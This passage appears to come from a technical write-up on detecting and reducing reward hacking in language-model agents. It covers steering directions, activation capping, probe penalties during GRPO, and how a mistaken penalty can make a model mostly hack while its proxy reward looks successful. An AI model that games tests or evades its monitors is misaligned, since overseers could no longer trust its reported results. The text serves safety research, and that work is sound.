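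A reward correlation could easily pick up this shared part. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a problem with working tests. It solves the problem honestly 30 times, hacks it 10 times and submits code that fails 20 times. In the other 40 attempts it runs out of time before deciding on anything. The resulting reward correlations are:

| Feature | Reward correlation | AUC, hacks against all others | AUC, hacks against honest solutions |
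|---|---|---|---|
| Solving honestly | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Reaching a decision | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Hacking | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decision feature ranks above the hacking feature. An analyst who read a few hacked transcripts could easily mistake the decision feature for a hacking feature, and an AUC of 0.72 would seem to support this. Only the comparison with honest solutions shows the mistake.

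Meek and colleagues scale the hacking and declining directions to length 1, then subtract the declining direction from the hacking direction to remove what they share. This requires labels for both decisions. The words most closely associated with the resulting direction included "trick" and "disguise". Pushing the model along this direction while it wrote short stories made the characters lie more often, so the direction seems to represent something broader than cheating on tests.

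The researchers then tested several ways to reduce hacking without retraining the model. One of them, activation capping, limits the strength of activations along the direction by removing any excess above a threshold. Without intervention, the agent hacked 27% of the impossible problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced the hack rate to 3% or less without a significant loss in problem-solving.

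The best result came from a vector optimised to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. Adding it brought the hack rate to 0% and the solve rate to 82%. The words associated with this vector had no obvious connection to hacking, so a vector can pass the intervention test without recognisably representing hacking. Written instructions against reward hacking reduced the hack rate to 2%. An internal intervention should at least match this before anyone prefers it, although instructions may become less reliable in long tasks.

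### Using internal scores during training

Fel and colleagues tested whether an internal score could prevent hacking during GRPO. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the model was not allowed to open a file with the exact target.

The researchers computed a direction for forbidden actions from labelled examples, so this method is grade 4. They scored each rollout by its highest value along that direction and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward.

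| Measure | Ordinary GRPO | Penalty on the labelled direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that open the forbidden file | 100% | Nearly 0% |
| Rollouts that solve the problem without it | 0% | 96–98% |

Both figures changed quickly, and most of the drop in hacking came within ten updates. Penalizing a random direction had no visible benefit, so the result is stronger evidence than a comparison with no penalty would be. Removing the offending rollouts from training worked in only one of three runs.

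The measure of honest success may include solutions that the designers would consider another shortcut. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could learn this pattern instead of opening the file, and its solutions would still count as honest.

A test on 512 chess puzzles, each with its own forbidden solution file, partly addresses this concern. The models had not trained on chess. Those trained with the penalty opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts. They solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

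Training against a probe can make that probe less reliable. After such training in the arithmetic game, a newly fitted linear probe still detected forbidden actions with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98, so the concept remained readable. Fitting a new probe requires more labelled examples.

A probe that detects a concept well may be a poor choice for intervention. Fel and colleagues show this with photographs in which land birds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water. They penalised a frozen image model's classifier for relying on the background, which they represented as a direction in the model's activations. Accuracy on the worst group of test images was about 90% when they used the average difference in activations between backgrounds, and about 80% when they used a trained probe. Training a probe finds the combination of activations that best separates the backgrounds,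 which may not be the direction in which activations move when the background changes.

A correct feature can also fail the intervention test because the penalty is too weak. Jiang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score. With λ = 0.5, a hack that gets the maximum detector score of 1 still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. In one setting, 81% of passing solutions were hacks at this strength, about the same as with no penalty. With λ at 2 or 10, hacks fell to 1–5% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%.

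Raising an internal score does not necessarily improve task performance, even if the score was previously associated with success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* scored action sequences using SAE features from Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The features had been associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers then generated several possible action sequences at a time and chose the one with the highest score.

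The internal score rose a lot, but the robot completed the task from only one of four starting conditions. It also succeeded once when the researchers chose sequences at random or ranked them by random features. When the original model acted normally, it succeeded all four times. With four trials per method, the difference could easily be chance, and the experiment involved no training. Still, it illustrates why features that correlate with success need an intervention test before anyone uses them as a reward.

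### Penalising the wrong feature

If an analyst mistakes the honest feature for the hack feature, a penalty does more than slow learning. In the group of eight programs, GRPO originally gives honest and special-cased solutions the same advantage. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a feature is present changes the advantages as follows:

| Penalty | Honest solutions | Special-cased programs | Failures |
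|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 0.5 on the honest feature | +0.16 | +1.44 | −1.12 |
| 1 on the honest feature | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 on the hack feature | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

With the full penalty, GRPO treats honest solutions exactly like failures and reinforces only the hacks. Even the smaller penalty gives hacks a large advantage over honest solutions.

The effect grows over training, and the formula for optimal training under a KL penalty gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the model starts with 30% honest solutions, 10% hacks and 60% failures, and the optimisation strength is 4.

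| Penalty during training | Honest solutions | Hacks | Visible tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 24% | 97% |
| 0.5 on the honest feature | 27% | 66% | 93% |
| 0.5 on the hack feature | 92% | 4% | 97% |

The mistaken penalty turns a mostly honest model into one that mostly hacks. Its pass rate on the visible tests rises from 40% to 93%, so the run would look successful to someone watching only the proxy reward.

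This calculation assumes that the feature is present in every honest solution and nowhere else, and that the model can't weaken the feature without changing its behaviour. Real features are noisier, and training might weaken the feature while leaving the honest solutions intact, which would make the damage smaller.

Experiments with real models suggest that how much a penalty harms performance depends on what the penalised feature does. When Beigi and colleagues removed a direction for coding success, accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.44, so weakening a goal-tracking feature can considerably reduce performance. By contrast, *From Rebound to Remedy* found that its more effective penalty made little difference when models could not edit the tests and had little opportunity to hack. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. If a score has little connection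 to success, penalising it removes reward from honest solutions roughly at random, and training still favours success.

A penalty on the feature that tracks reaching a decision would instead remove the agent's reason to finish. With a penalty of 1, honest solutions and hacks would both earn 0, the same as attempts that run out of time, while submitting failed code would earn −1.

A short trial can catch these mistakes before a long run. The analyst can copy a checkpoint, train one copy with the penalty and one without it, and run hidden tests on a sample of passing rollouts from each. In the example, 75% of passing rollouts are honest without a penalty. The share falls to 29% with a penalty on the honest feature and rises to 96% with a penalty on the hack feature, so 100 hidden-test results from each copy would be enough to detect either change.
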